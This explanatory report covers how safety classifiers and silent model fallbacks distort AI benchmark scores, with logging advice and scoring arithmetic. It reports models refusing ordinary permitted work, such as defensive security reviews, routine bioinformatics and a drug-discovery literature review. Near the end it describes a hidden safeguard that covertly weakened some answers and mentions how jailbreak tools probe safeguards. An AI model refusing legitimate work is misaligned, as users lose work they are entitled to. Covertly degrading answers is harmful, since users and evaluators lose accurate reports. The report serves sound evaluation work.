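Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that after a switch in the apps, later messages in the conversation also go to Opus until the user switches back. A tester who asks 50 questions in one conversation may get Fable 5's answers only up to the first flagged question. Starting a new conversation for each task avoids this problem, but material the tester never typed can still trigger a switch, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and the app's memory of earlier chats.

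*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) warns that the API has no account-wide switch for fallback, so every call needs the setting. Retry code and subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) often build their own requests and can leave it out. If a harness's subagents omit the setting, the main agent falls back while they receive refusals within the same task.

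Claude Code can export a log of its activity, in which refusals have their own event, `api_refusal`, because they don't count as errors. A field in this event shows whether the API had already retried the request on another model. If that model also refuses, one turn produces two refusal events, so the number of events can exceed the number of unanswered requests. The `api_request` event records the name of the model used.

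The fallback model also varies. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, Claude Code reruns Fable 5's flagged cybersecurity requests on Opus 4.8 and its flagged biology requests on Opus 5. AISI lists Opus 4.8 as the only fallback the API permits for Fable 5. A flagged biology question could therefore go to Opus 5 in Claude Code but to Opus 4.8 in an Inspect run. Opus 5 has its own biology classifiers and no fallback for the requests they flag, so a biology task in Claude Code can start on Fable 5, move to Opus 5 at the first flagged request and end in a refusal at the next flagged request.

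Several other details of Claude Code affect a test:

- The first request includes information about the working folder, such as its name and the state of its files. A folder full of security exercises can trigger a fallback before the tester has asked anything unusual.
- After a fallback, the session keeps its effort level. Anthropic calibrates the levels separately for each model, so "medium" on one model does not mean the same amount of reasoning as "medium" on another.
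- The short name "opus" leads to Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own API but to Opus 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry, a cloud service that also hosts Claude.
- Before version 2.1.219, Claude Code sent all of Fable 5's flagged requests to the provider's default Opus model. The version of the program therefore belongs in the record.

Anthropic has kept this design in its newest model, Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, many cybersecurity and biology queries go to less capable models if the safeguards flag them.

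### What to save from an API response

When fallback is on, Anthropic reports a switch between models in three parts of the response. The `model` field contains the name of the model that produced the returned message. A `fallback` block marks each point where a switch happened. The `usage.iterations` list has an entry for every attempt, including refusals, with the number of tokens it used.

Bricken and colleagues recommend the list of attempts as the reliable check, because the handover marker is sometimes missing. For about an hour after a conversation falls back, Anthropic's server sends later turns straight to the fallback model, which Anthropic calls sticky routing. Fable 5 doesn't receive those turns, so it can't decline them, and the response contains no marker. A tester who counts markers would wrongly attribute those turns to Fable 5.

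Sticky routing may also interfere with repeated runs. The server identifies a conversation by a hash, a short code computed from its earlier text. Two runs of the same task can begin with identical text, and it is unclear whether the second would then go straight to the fallback model. If it did, five runs would not give Fable 5 five independent chances to answer. A tester can check whether Fable 5 attempted the first turn of each run, or space the runs more than an hour apart.

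Streaming, in which the server sends an answer piece by piece as the model writes it, changes what happens when a classifier interrupts partway through. On a streaming request, the fallback model continues from the text already written. Otherwise the server drops that text, and the fallback model answers without seeing it. Two testers with the same prompts and models could therefore be grading answers produced differently. A safety assessor who counts help given before a refusal should turn streaming on and save every piece, because a non-streaming fallback response retains only the token count of the interrupted attempt. Anthropic advises developers to discard partial output after a refusal, which is sensible for a product but would remove the text this assessor needs.

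Heavy traffic can also turn fallbacks into refusals. If the fallback model has reached its rate limit, the server returns the original refusal and names a model for the retry in the `recommended_model` field. A tester who runs hundreds of tasks in parallel should save that field. Without it, a refusal caused by the tester's own traffic looks the same as one any customer would have received.

### Fallbacks in Inspect

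Inspect records much of this information. Its `fallback_models` option takes up to three models, which the API tries in order when a classifier declines a request. Inspect saves the name of the model that produced each answer. If that was a fallback model, Inspect also saves the name of the requested model, the number of requests that fell back and the chain of handovers. A turn that sticky routing sent straight to the fallback model gets the same kind of entry with an empty chain, so it still counts as a fallback.

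Inspect then adds up the fallbacks for each task, and a tester can filter the results to find tasks with at least one. The total includes fallbacks by subagents and by the model that grades the answers. If Fable 5 is both the tested model and the grader, a task can show a fallback even though the tested model answered every request itself. Inspect lists fallbacks by requested model, so using a different model as the grader lets a tester separate the grader's fallbacks from the tested model's.

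For testers who don't want fallbacks, the `fail_on_refusal` option turns a refusal into an error that includes the model's name and the category of the refusal. It needs some care:

- By default, one error stops the entire evaluation. To continue past refusals, the tester has to tell Inspect to tolerate errors.
- The option also applies to graders unless the tester exempts them.
- Some agent programs catch all errors and carry on, which hides the refusal again.
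- Retries come first. Inspect's `deepagent()` agent retries a refusal three times by default, while its `react()` agent doesn't retry unless the tester asks for it, so the same model can show different refusal counts under each.

A short trial run with `fail_on_refusal` turned on can show how many tasks are affected before you pay for the full evaluation.

UK AISI reports that when a fallback succeeds, the tester does not learn which category of classifier stopped the original request, because the API gives the category only if the request ends in a refusal. A cybersecurity evaluation could therefore include fallbacks triggered by something unrelated, such as a prompt that asks the model to write out its reasoning. This gap seems to be closing. Anthropic's current documentation shows the category inside the handover marker, so a tester who saves the raw response may be able to recover it.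 However, Claude Code's refusal event still omits the category after a successful fallback.

The other gap is that Inspect ignores the option, with a warning, on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Azure, and in batch mode, where a tester submits many requests together for later processing. The same command can therefore produce an as-served score on Anthropic's API and a refusal-as-failure score on Bedrock. Batch results are especially easy to misread because Anthropic labels a refused item as "succeeded".

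### GPT-5.3-Codex and the model name in the log

In February 2026, some users of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex discovered from their logs that an older model was answering. *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, describes one user's experience. The user had been working with the model since the morning of 12 February, but in the afternoon it became much slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging in Codex and found the model name "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" in the completed response.

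A post in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, relayed the company's explanation that cybersecurity checks were rerouting these users, who could regain access to the newer model by verifying their identity. OpenAI planned to add notifications to all its Codex products. OpenAI said in its description of the verification program that automated classifiers look for suspicious activity, and that developers doing cybersecurity work might be affected while it calibrated the classifiers. A follow-up on Hacker News reported that the rerouting had returned even after verification.

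The log line comes from a single user, but OpenAI's explanation confirms that such rerouting took place. The user noticed it because the model felt slower, but an automated harness would not detect the change that way. A benchmark run through Codex that day could have tested GPT-5.3-Codex in the morning and GPT-5.2 in the afternoon, then reported a single score for GPT-5.3-Codex.

*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) suggests that users who suspect a reroute send Codex a trivial command and read the model field in its output. This can reveal a reroute that affects the whole account, but it would miss one that depends on a request's content, so a tester needs to save the field for every request.

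OpenAI's API behaves differently from Codex. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers its more recent cybersecurity models, suspicious activity can lead to a `cyber_policy` error and a temporary loss of access. If the customer hasn't given each end user a separate identifier, the whole organization can lose access. A set of hacking tasks could therefore cause later, harmless tasks to fail. If the harness saves only "error", testers couldn't tell these failures from ordinary outages and might rerun the tasks in the hope of a better result.

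### The route receipt proposal

Schmalbach proposed a standard form for these records in May 2026. Under the proposal, a provider would issue a "route receipt" for each answer, a short record of how it served the request. Like a shop receipt, it would describe the transaction and not the company's internal workings, so it would leave out the model's hidden reasoning and the router's rules. Every receipt would have to include:

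- an identifier for the receipt and the request, the time, and the version of the format
- whether the requested name is fixed, moves between versions or belongs to a router
- whether a fallback occurred
- whether a safety system intervened
- the type of region that processed the request
- whether the answer was complete
- which facts the provider has withheld, and why

The entry for withheld facts is useful because an empty field could mean either that nothing happened or that the provider chose not to disclose what happened. The receipt would show which, and an explicit record of "no fallback" would be evidence that none occurred.

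Optional fields record the requested and actual models, the service tier, the effort level, the tools used and any shortening of the input. Making the model names optional is a weakness for evaluators, because a valid receipt could omit which model answered. The format also has no field for the system prompt or for the point in an answer where another model took over, although providers can add their own fields.

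Schmalbach illustrates the proposal with a fictional company whose contract summaries begin to omit exceptions. The receipt shows that no fallback occurred, that the request got the service tier the company paid for, and that the "latest" name in the request pointed to a version from 18 April. The engineers then find that their earlier validation run tested a version from 2 March. The receipt leaves them far fewer possibilities to check, though it doesn't prove that the update caused the error.

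As of 29 April 2026, none of the eight platforms and serving programs in Schmalbach's survey documented a portable record of the full route behind each answer.

| Platform | Documented facts about the route | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Service tier, web searches, citations | The version behind a moving name; a general fallback record |
| Anthropic API | Service tier, web searches, citations | The exact version; the full fallback path |
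| Amazon Bedrock | Service tier, model chosen by its router | Tool searches; the region for each request |
| Google Vertex AI and Gemini | Stable and "latest" names, thinking budget, routing settings | The route actually used |
| Microsoft Foundry | Notices of model changes, router modes | Any route record for each answer |
| OpenRouter | Routing settings, the fallback model used | Tool searches; a single combined record |
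| vLLM and SGLang (software for running models on one's own computers) | Settings, logs or performance measurements visible to the operator | A portable record for each answer |

Schmalbach did not send test requests, so a platform may return more or less than the table shows. The Anthropic row is also partly out of date, because Anthropic now returns a list of attempts that fills much of the gap in the fallback path. Until there is a common standard, testers can assemble something close to a receipt from the fields each provider already returns.

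### A logging procedure

Before the run, the tester should fix as much of the route as possible and write down the rest.

- Request a full, dated model name where one exists, and not a short name or "latest".
- Set the effort level, tools, service tier, host, streaming and fallback models explicitly, even where the default seems right, because defaults change.
- Apply the same settings to subagents, retries and graders, or record how theirs differ.
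- Save the system prompt and the versions of the harness and any coding program.
- Send one harmless request and one that the classifiers are likely to flag, and confirm that the log distinguishes them.

During the run, the tester should save the raw response to every request, including failed attempts and retries. The essential fields are the time, request identifier, requested model, model that answered, list of attempts, any handover marker and its category, stop reason, service tier and any error code. If the harness picks fallback models during outages, it should also record the reason for each switch, because the reason can affect how long the switch lasts. Claude Code, for example, returns to the original model on the next message after an outage, but stays on the fallback model after a safety fallback.

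After the run, the tester can combine the request records into one summary per task. The summary should include how many requests each model answered, how many a classifier declined and in which categories, when the first handover happened, which model gave the final answer, and whether any request ended in a refusal or an error. If part of a record is missing, the tester should enter "unknown" rather than "no fallback". Comparing the number of requests sent with the number of records saved will help find some of the missing data.

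In an invented example, an agent has to find a flaw in a small web program. The tester uses the Claude API with streaming on, high effort, no web search and Opus 4.8 as the only fallback.

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:03:10 | 14:03:52 | 14:05:21 |
| Requested model | Fable 5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5 |
| Model that answered | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Attempts listed | Fable 5 | Fable 5, then Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
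| Handover marker | None | Yes, category "cyber" | None |
| Outcome | Agent runs a command | Agent runs a command | Final answer |

The task summary would show three requests, one answered by Fable 5 and two by Opus 4.8. It would also show one declined attempt, in the cybersecurity category, the first handover at request 2, a final answer from Opus 4.8, and no unanswered refusals or errors. Inspect would count two fallbacks. A tester who saved only the requested model's name would attribute the whole task to Fable 5, and one who relied on handover markers would miss that Opus 4.8 also wrote the final answer. Even the full record contains only what the provider reports, so it would look the same if Anthropic had changed Fable 5 without changing its name.

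## Scoring runs in which another model answered

With a summary of each task, a tester can separate the tasks the named model finished alone from those handed over, meaning that another model answered at least once. The tester can then calculate most of the scores they might report from three numbers: the share of tasks handed over (*f*), the score on the tasks the named model finished alone (*U*) and the score on the handed-over tasks (*H*).

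as-served score = (1 − *f*) × *U* + *f* × *H*

Handed-over tasks earn no credit in the refusal-as-failure score, so that score equals (1 − *f*) × *U*. The two scores differ by *f* × *H*, the credit earned with another model's help. Only the safeguards-off score needs a separate run.

### Working back from published scores

Vals AI published enough about Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, for a reader to work out all three numbers. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line coding tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 85.02% with fallback on. The score fell to 79.03% when Vals AI counted the 23 fallback-assisted tasks, out of 267, as failures. These percentages correspond to 227 and 211 passes, so 16 of the 23 fallback-assisted tasks passed.

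| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 | Tasks | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished by Fable 5.1 alone | 244 | 211 | 86.5% |
| Handed over | 23 | 16 | 69.6% |
| All | 267 | 227 | 85.0% |

The three scores are close because Fable 5.1 handed over only 8.6% of the tasks. On another benchmark, SRE Bench, it handed over 195 of 262 tasks (74.4%). The as-served score was 22.90% (60 passes), and the refusal-as-failure score was 10.69% (28 passes). Fable 5.1 therefore passed 28 of the 67 tasks it finished alone (41.8%), and 32 of the 195 handed-over tasks passed (16.4%). The score for the same run is 10.7%, 22.9% or 41.8% depending on the scoring rule, so each figure is hard to interpret unless the rule is stated with it.

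The score on handed-over tasks is not the fallback model's own score, because that model may have taken over a half-finished task and Vals AI used two fallback models, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. The Terminal-Bench sample is also too small to show that the handed-over tasks went worse than the rest. With 16 passes in 23 tasks, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 84%.

Counting fallbacks as failures after a run is also slightly different from running the test with fallback turned off, because the classifiers might stop different tasks in a new run and some harnesses retry after a refusal.

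The formula works for partial credit as well as for passes and failures, because both are averaged over tasks. It doesn't work for Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports one such rating, 1932 for the model on GDPval-AA, a test of office work. A hallucination rate needs different weights. Artificial Analysis calculates it only over the questions a model did not get right, so the fallback model's weight is its share of those questions, not of the whole test.

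### Bounds when a report gives less

Most reports omit at least one of the three numbers, but a reader can often still work out a range. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and that 20.9% of its trials hit a safety refusal and fell back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not say how many of those trials passed.

The refusal-as-failure score is lowest if every handed-over trial passed, because all 20.9 points then come off the total, leaving 63.4%. It is highest if Fable 5 passed every trial it finished alone. Those trials make up 79.1% of the total, so the score cannot exceed 79.1%. In general, if *S* is the as-served score:

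- the refusal-as-failure score is at least *S* − *f*, or zero if that is negative
- it is at most *S* or 1 − *f*, whichever is smaller

Dividing both ends by 0.791 puts the unaided-task score between about 80% and 100%. These ranges hold regardless of which tasks the classifiers stopped. The range for the refusal-as-failure score is also never wider than the fallback rate *f*, so a low rate leaves little uncertainty about that score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Fable 5 at 53% with 9% of tasks falling back, so the refusal-as-failure score must lie between 44% and 53%.

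Anthropic also ran Terminal-Bench on Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity safeguards, at the same effort level and with the same harness. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, and Opus 4.8 on its own scored 82.7%. The newer weights were 5.3 points ahead of Opus 4.8 with the safeguards off, but the public version was only 1.6 points ahead.

The Mythos 5 result can narrow the range if Anthropic is right that the two versions perform effectively the same when no fallback occurs. Other scores in the card give some support for this. Fable 5 scored 80% on SWE-bench Pro against 80.3% for Mythos 5, and both scored 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer. If the two also perform the same on Terminal-Bench, Mythos 5 earned at least 67.1 of its 88.0 points on the trials that Fable 5 finished alone, because the other trials could add at most 20.9 points. Fable 5's score with refusals counted as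 failures would then lie between 67.1% and 79.1%.

The same reasoning suggests that handing trials over lowered Fable 5's score. The 3.7-point gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 would have to come entirely from the handed-over fifth of trials, where Mythos 5 would have been about 18 points ahead (3.7 ÷ 0.209). Mythos 5 could pass at most 100% of those trials, so the fallback runs passed at most about 82%. These figures are rough because random variation of a point or two in either overall score would shift the 18-point figure by five or ten points.

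GPQA Diamond is the reverse case, because both scores are public but the number of fallbacks is not. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists 93.18% with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives 55.56% when refusals count as failures. The difference of 37.6 points comes from questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so at least 37.6% of the questions went to it. Fable 5 answered 55.56% correctly itself, so at most 44.4% went to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore scored between 89% and 100% on the questions it answered, and Opus 4.8 scored between 85% and 100% on the rest.

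In Anthropic's own test, Mythos 5 scored 94.1% on GPQA Diamond, less than a point above the as-served result of 93.18%. Opus 4.8 evidently does well on these questions too, and Anthropic regards the benchmark as saturated, meaning too easy to separate the best models. A reader who saw only the as-served score would have no reason to suspect that another model had answered about two questions in five. When refusals were counted as failures, Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th, below many models that are much weaker at science, because the classifiers react to such a broad range of questions.

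Reporting scores with and without fallback answers can leave the fallback rate almost unknown if the number of fallbacks is missing. On Legal Research Bench, Vals AI reported 55.29% for Fable 5.1, and 54.33% when fallback-assisted tasks were counted as failures. The drop means that about 1% of tasks were handed to another model and passed. Tasks that were handed over and failed count as failures in both scores, so they don't affect the drop. The fallback rate could therefore be anywhere from about 1% to almost 46%, and the small drop is not evidence that fallbacks were rare.

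### ProgramBench and a fallback rate of 100%

In ProgramBench, a model gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to write code that behaves the same way. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers block this kind of work, and a chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives Fable 5's fallback rate on the benchmark as 100%.

When every task is handed over (*f* = 1), the as-served score would be an Opus 4.8 result under Fable 5's name. The refusal-as-failure score is zero however good the weights are, and the unaided-task score is undefined because there are no tasks to average. For this reason, Anthropic published no ProgramBench score for Fable 5. It reported 84–93% for Mythos 5 and 79–88% for Opus 4.8, depending on the number of attempts. Leaving out the Fable 5 score was the right choice for a table about capability, but a company that wants to rebuild old software would still need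 to know that the public version won't do it.

### How evaluators chose a score

Artificial Analysis includes the fallback model's answers when it scores a model. In June it ran Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as the fallback and published one blended score for each test, along with the overall fallback rate. Fable 5 ranked first on its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, with a score of 64.9. Artificial Analysis (2026) used the same approach for Fable 5.1 in September, with Anthropic's default server-side fallback, which sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Readers can't work out from these blended scores how the named model did alone.

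Vals AI turned fallback on because the API refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions, then published a second set of scores that counted tasks assisted by the fallback model as failures. Counting them this way lowered Fable 5's overall Vals Index by about 0.2 points, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered its GPQA Diamond score by 37.6 points. An average over many tests can therefore hide a large effect in one field. Publishing both sets of scores is the most useful practice described here, especially when the number of assisted tasks is also given, as Vals AI did for Terminal-Bench and SRE Bench.

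Agents' Last Exam reports results for "untouched" tasks, which Fable 5 completed alone, separately from a composite that includes Opus 4.8's work. The test ran in Claude Code, where fallback is automatic, so switches to Opus 4.8 had to be found in the log.

In *Claude Fable 5 vs Opus 4.8*, Fortuin and Fernandez (2026) compared the models on coding-agent work for the software company Tessl, with fallback off. They averaged only over tasks that both models completed, which excluded refused tasks.

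BridgeMind, which runs the coding test BridgeBench, gave Fable 5 zeros on most of the debugging tasks in one run. Zeros are a poor measure of debugging skill if the model never started the tasks.

ARC Prize initially published no score for Fable 5 because of a conflict over data retention, not because of refusals. Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, but ARC Prize's testing policy requires providers to retain no data, because its test tasks lose their value if they leak into training. The ARC Prize results page now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-3 entry is blank, which means that the data is missing, not that the model failed.

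Anthropic's system card reports Fable 5 scores that include fallback to Opus 4.8, but for many tests it gives only the Mythos 5 score. The card's summary table lists 16.9 for Mythos 5 and 13.3 for Fable 5 on a legal benchmark. These scores come from different sets of tasks, one public and one held out, so the difference can't be used to measure the effect of the safeguards.

Evaluators that treat fallbacks the same way can still report different scores. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 91.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and Vals AI gave it 85.02%, though both ran it at maximum effort and counted fallback answers. This 6.4-point gap is larger than the 6.0-point gap between Vals AI's own two scores. The harness may account for some of the difference, since Anthropic found that one harness for this benchmark caused 2.7 times as many timeouts as another at the same effort level.

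### Published figures that do not add up

The mixture formula can also be used to check a report that gives all of its parts. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam. The pass rate was 22.8% on the tasks it answered itself and 17.6% on the diverted tasks. The composite should therefore be 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6, or 21.0%, but the reported figure was 22.0%.

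Rounding cannot explain a full-point difference. For the composite to be 22.0%, the diverted share would have to be about 15% (0.8 ÷ 5.2), less than half of the reported 35%. The reported share may include tasks on which a refusal occurred but the team did not class the result as diverted, or the percentages may come from different sets of runs. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* defines the pass rate as the share of tasks an agent fully completed, and lists a separate score that includes partial credit. Mixing the two could also produce a mismatch. The current leaderboard can't show which explanation is right, because it covers a newer set of 122 tasks and does not list Fable 5.

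GPT-5.5, which has no such fallback, passed 23.8% in the comparison on untouched tasks and 24.0% in the composite comparison. If those figures cover the same tasks as Fable 5's, GPT-5.5 passed about 24% of the diverted tasks assuming their share was 35%, or about 25% assuming it was 15%. In either case, the diverted tasks would then have been no harder for GPT-5.5 than the others, so Fable 5's lower result on them would be due to Opus 4.8 or to the switch partway through.

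BridgeMind reported a debugging score of 25.9, with nine of the twelve tasks scored zero. If each task counts equally and has a maximum of 100, the highest possible average with nine zeros is 25.0. The tasks may carry different weights, the score may include something besides correctness, or one of the two numbers may be wrong. The 25.9 is best left out of comparisons until BridgeMind's formula explains the discrepancy. Even a corrected score near 25 would be misleading, because it would mean that the model did almost perfectly on the three tasks not scored zero.

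### Why fallback rates are hard to compare

Published fallback rates for the Fable models range from 2% on GDPval-AA to 100% on ProgramBench. Much of the variation comes from the choice of tasks, but the rates also measure different things.

| Where the rate comes from | Model | Rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, average customer use | Fable 5 | Under 5% | Sessions |
| Artificial Analysis, GDPval-AA | Fable 5 | 2% | Tasks |
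| Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index | Fable 5 | About 8% | Tasks |
| Anthropic, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5 | 20.9% | Trials |
| Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index | Fable 5.1 | About 4% | Output tokens |
| Vals AI, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5.1 | 8.6% | Tasks |
| Vals AI, SRE Bench | Fable 5.1 | 74.4% | Tasks |

A session or an agent's task can contain many requests, and the whole of it counts as having a fallback if even one request is flagged. If each request independently has a 0.5% chance of a fallback, the chance of at least one in *n* requests is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is 0.5% for one request, 9.5% for 20 and 39% for 100. Two products with identical classifiers and equally harmless users could therefore report very different rates per session if one is used for chatting and the other for long programming jobs.

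A fallback rate measured by output tokens depends on how long the answers are. Suppose a test has 50 science questions at 2,000 tokens each and 50 agent tasks at 40,000 tokens each, or 2.1 million tokens in all. If eight science questions go to the fallback model, the rate is 8% of tasks but only 0.8% of tokens. If eight agent tasks switch to the fallback model halfway through, the rate is still 8% of tasks, but that model writes 160,000 tokens, or 7.6% of the total. Artificial Analysis's figure fell from 8% in June to 4% in September, but this does not show that fallbacks became half as common, because both the unit and the model changed.

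A per-trial rate doesn't show how fallbacks are distributed across tasks. Anthropic's 20.9% corresponds to 93 of 445 trials, five for each of 89 tasks. As few as 19 tasks could account for all 93 fallbacks, in which case a tester could identify those tasks and set them aside. But the fallbacks could also be spread so that every task had at least one, and then setting aside the affected tasks would leave none.

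The harness also affects the refusal rate. In more than 10,000 runs of Fable 5.1 on biology benchmarks, LatchBio found that the model refused more often in a harness called Pi than in Claude Code on every benchmark it compared. On SpatialBench-Verified, the refusal rate was 49.3% in Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code on all the benchmarks outside biosecurity. A refusal rate measured in one harness therefore can't be assumed to hold for the same model in another.

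A reported refusal rate of zero also needs checking. Compagna (2026), writing for the security company Endor Labs, described a test of Fable 5 in Claude Code on 200 tasks that involved fixing real software vulnerabilities. Compagna reported no safety refusals, which is surprising given the other results. Repairing code may trigger the classifiers less often than attacking it. But fallback is automatic in Claude Code, so a tester who looked only for refusals could have missed runs in which another model answered.

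### Unaided tasks are a selected sample

The 86.5% that Fable 5.1 scored alone on Terminal-Bench covers only the tasks that the classifiers let through. Those tasks are not a random sample of the benchmark, so the score is a less pure measure of the model than it appears.

LatchBio's results show how strong the selection can be. Fable 5.1 nearly always refused tasks about pathogens, such as how viruses evade immunity, and also refused some that seem much less dangerous, such as how genetic variants affect a patient's response to a drug. It never refused questions about zebrafish or mice and seldom refused to write routine data-processing code. An unaided-task score from these benchmarks would mostly cover animal studies and data processing, but a reader would probably take it as a score for biology.

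On the TxBench-PP benchmark, Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of 100 tasks. Even if it had got all seven right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on similar tasks would extend down to 59%, and the result would not measure its performance on the other 93. LatchBio decided that a numerical comparison with Opus 5 was too difficult under these conditions and described individual tasks instead. In one, Fable 5.1 detected that a tool's default cutoff was wrong for the question, and Opus 5 did not. Such examples can show that a model can do something, but not how often it does.

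If hard tasks are dropped, the model's score on the tasks it answered itself will overestimate its score on the whole test. But the classifiers may also remove tasks on which the model would have done very well. Mythos 5 had its clearest lead over Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity, where Fable 5's classifiers are strictest, so dropping those tasks would hide much of the improvement.

On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1's pass rate was 41.8% in runs it completed alone and 16.4% in runs where fallback models helped. Fable 5.1 may be much better than the Opus models, the tasks that didn't trigger the classifiers may have been easier, or the fallback models may have struggled with half-finished work. The published scores fit all three explanations. A tester would have to run the Opus models from the start on all 262 tasks to tell them apart.

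A safeguard may affect a task even when no fallback occurs. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, one safeguard weakened the model's answers to requests about developing frontier language models, without a refusal or a notice. Anthropic replaced it with a visible fallback on 11 June, the day after Fortuin and Fernandez ran their tests. They point out that any effect on their results would have appeared only as weaker answers. The same is true of other tests from the first two days that included such requests. No log would have shown which tasks were affected, so they would have counted as unaided.

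### Comparing models on the same tasks

To compare two models fairly, a tester should run both on every task, including those where one falls back. The invented results below are for Fable 5 with fallback and for Opus 4.8 run from the start of each task.

| Tasks | Fable 5 with fallback | Opus 4.8 alone |
|---|---|---|
| 60 that Fable 5 finished alone | 45 passed (75%) | 42 passed (70%) |
| 40 that Fable 5 handed over | 8 passed (20%) | 10 passed (25%) |
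| All 100 | 53% | 52% |

A careless report would set Fable 5's 75% beside Opus 4.8's overall 52% and announce a lead of 23 points. On the 60 tasks that Fable 5 finished alone, its lead is 5 points. For a customer choosing between the two services, the lead is 1 point. The mixture formula splits that point into its parts. If *U*′ and *H*′ are Opus 4.8's scores on the same two sets of tasks, then:

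difference in as-served scores = (1 − *f*) × (*U* − *U*′) + *f* × (*H* − *H*′)

Here this is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5, or 3 − 2. The service gained three points on the tasks Fable 5 kept and lost two on the tasks it handed over. Opus 4.8 did better on those tasks when it started them than when it took over from Fable 5. A developer might therefore send such tasks straight to Opus 4.8, which is also cheaper. Since a task may fall back in one run and not in the next, the tester should sort tasks into the two sets by how often they fall back over several runs.

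For pass-or-fail tasks, a table showing which model solved each task is more informative than two averages. Snorkel AI's *Fable 5.1 on Frontier Coding Tasks* gives one for a curated set of 27 tasks that Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 both attempted. Both models solved 18 of the tasks at least once, and both failed 2. Opus 5 alone solved 5, and Fable 5.1 alone solved 2. The overall result appears to clearly favor Opus 5, which solved 23 tasks (85%) to Fable 5.1's 20 (74%).

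Only the seven tasks on which the models differed help show which is better. If each model were equally likely to win such a task, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 2 would occur about 45% of the time. The test therefore gives very little evidence that Opus 5 is better overall. Snorkel AI also found that the difference was concentrated in managing software builds and dependencies, where Fable 5.1 passed 18% and Opus 5 passed 67%. The company treats its category results as descriptive, which is sensible for such a small set.

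Evaluators who compare models on the same tasks must still decide how to count refusals. In the Tessl comparison, Fortuin and Fernandez gave each model a set of written instructions, called a skill, for each task, and scored how well it followed the instructions and whether it reached the goal. Over 917 shared tasks, Fable 5 averaged 92.9 and Opus 4.8 averaged 92.0. Fable 5 refused another 26 tasks that Opus 4.8 completed, including four defensive security reviews, five routine bioinformatics jobs and a literature review on AI in drug discovery. Fortuin and Fernandez left these 26 tasks out of the averages and said so clearly.

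If the 26 refusals are added back as zeros, Fable 5's average over 943 tasks is 92.9 × 917 ÷ 943, or 90.3. If Opus 4.8 did as well on those 26 tasks as on the rest, its average stays at 92.0 and it takes the lead by 1.7 points. The company's published averages don't include Opus 4.8's score on the 26 tasks, but it would lead as long as it averaged more than about 32 on them. If fallback had been on, and Opus 4.8 had scored the same after a handover as it did alone, Fable 5 would have kept a lead of about 0.9 points.

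## Checking for changes the provider does not report

A tester scoring a mixed run has to rely on the provider's report of which model answered. That report could not reveal the safeguard that quietly weakened some of Fable 5's answers in June 2026, because no other model was involved.

### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

The original system card for Fable 5 described limits on requests about developing frontier language models, such as building training pipelines or designing AI chips. Anthropic replaced the passage two days after launch, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), a forum post from the day in between, reproduces it in full. Unlike the safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, these limits left Fable 5 to answer the request itself. Anthropic named three methods it might use to make the answers less effective:

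- prompt modification, which changes the text that reaches the model
- steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes behavior by training a small number of weights

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Its launch announcement described the other safeguards but not this one.

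The revised card keeps the reasons for restricting these requests. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a ban does little to stop the developers who are most willing to break it.

Anthropic explained the secrecy only after the criticism began. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, with very few false positives, and ready sooner. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* defends the secrecy on similar grounds, saying that automated jailbreak tools try many prompts and learn from the ones that get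 through, and that they learn little from a slightly worse answer. But it also asks why, if secrecy works so well, Anthropic did not use it for cyberattacks, which seem more urgent.

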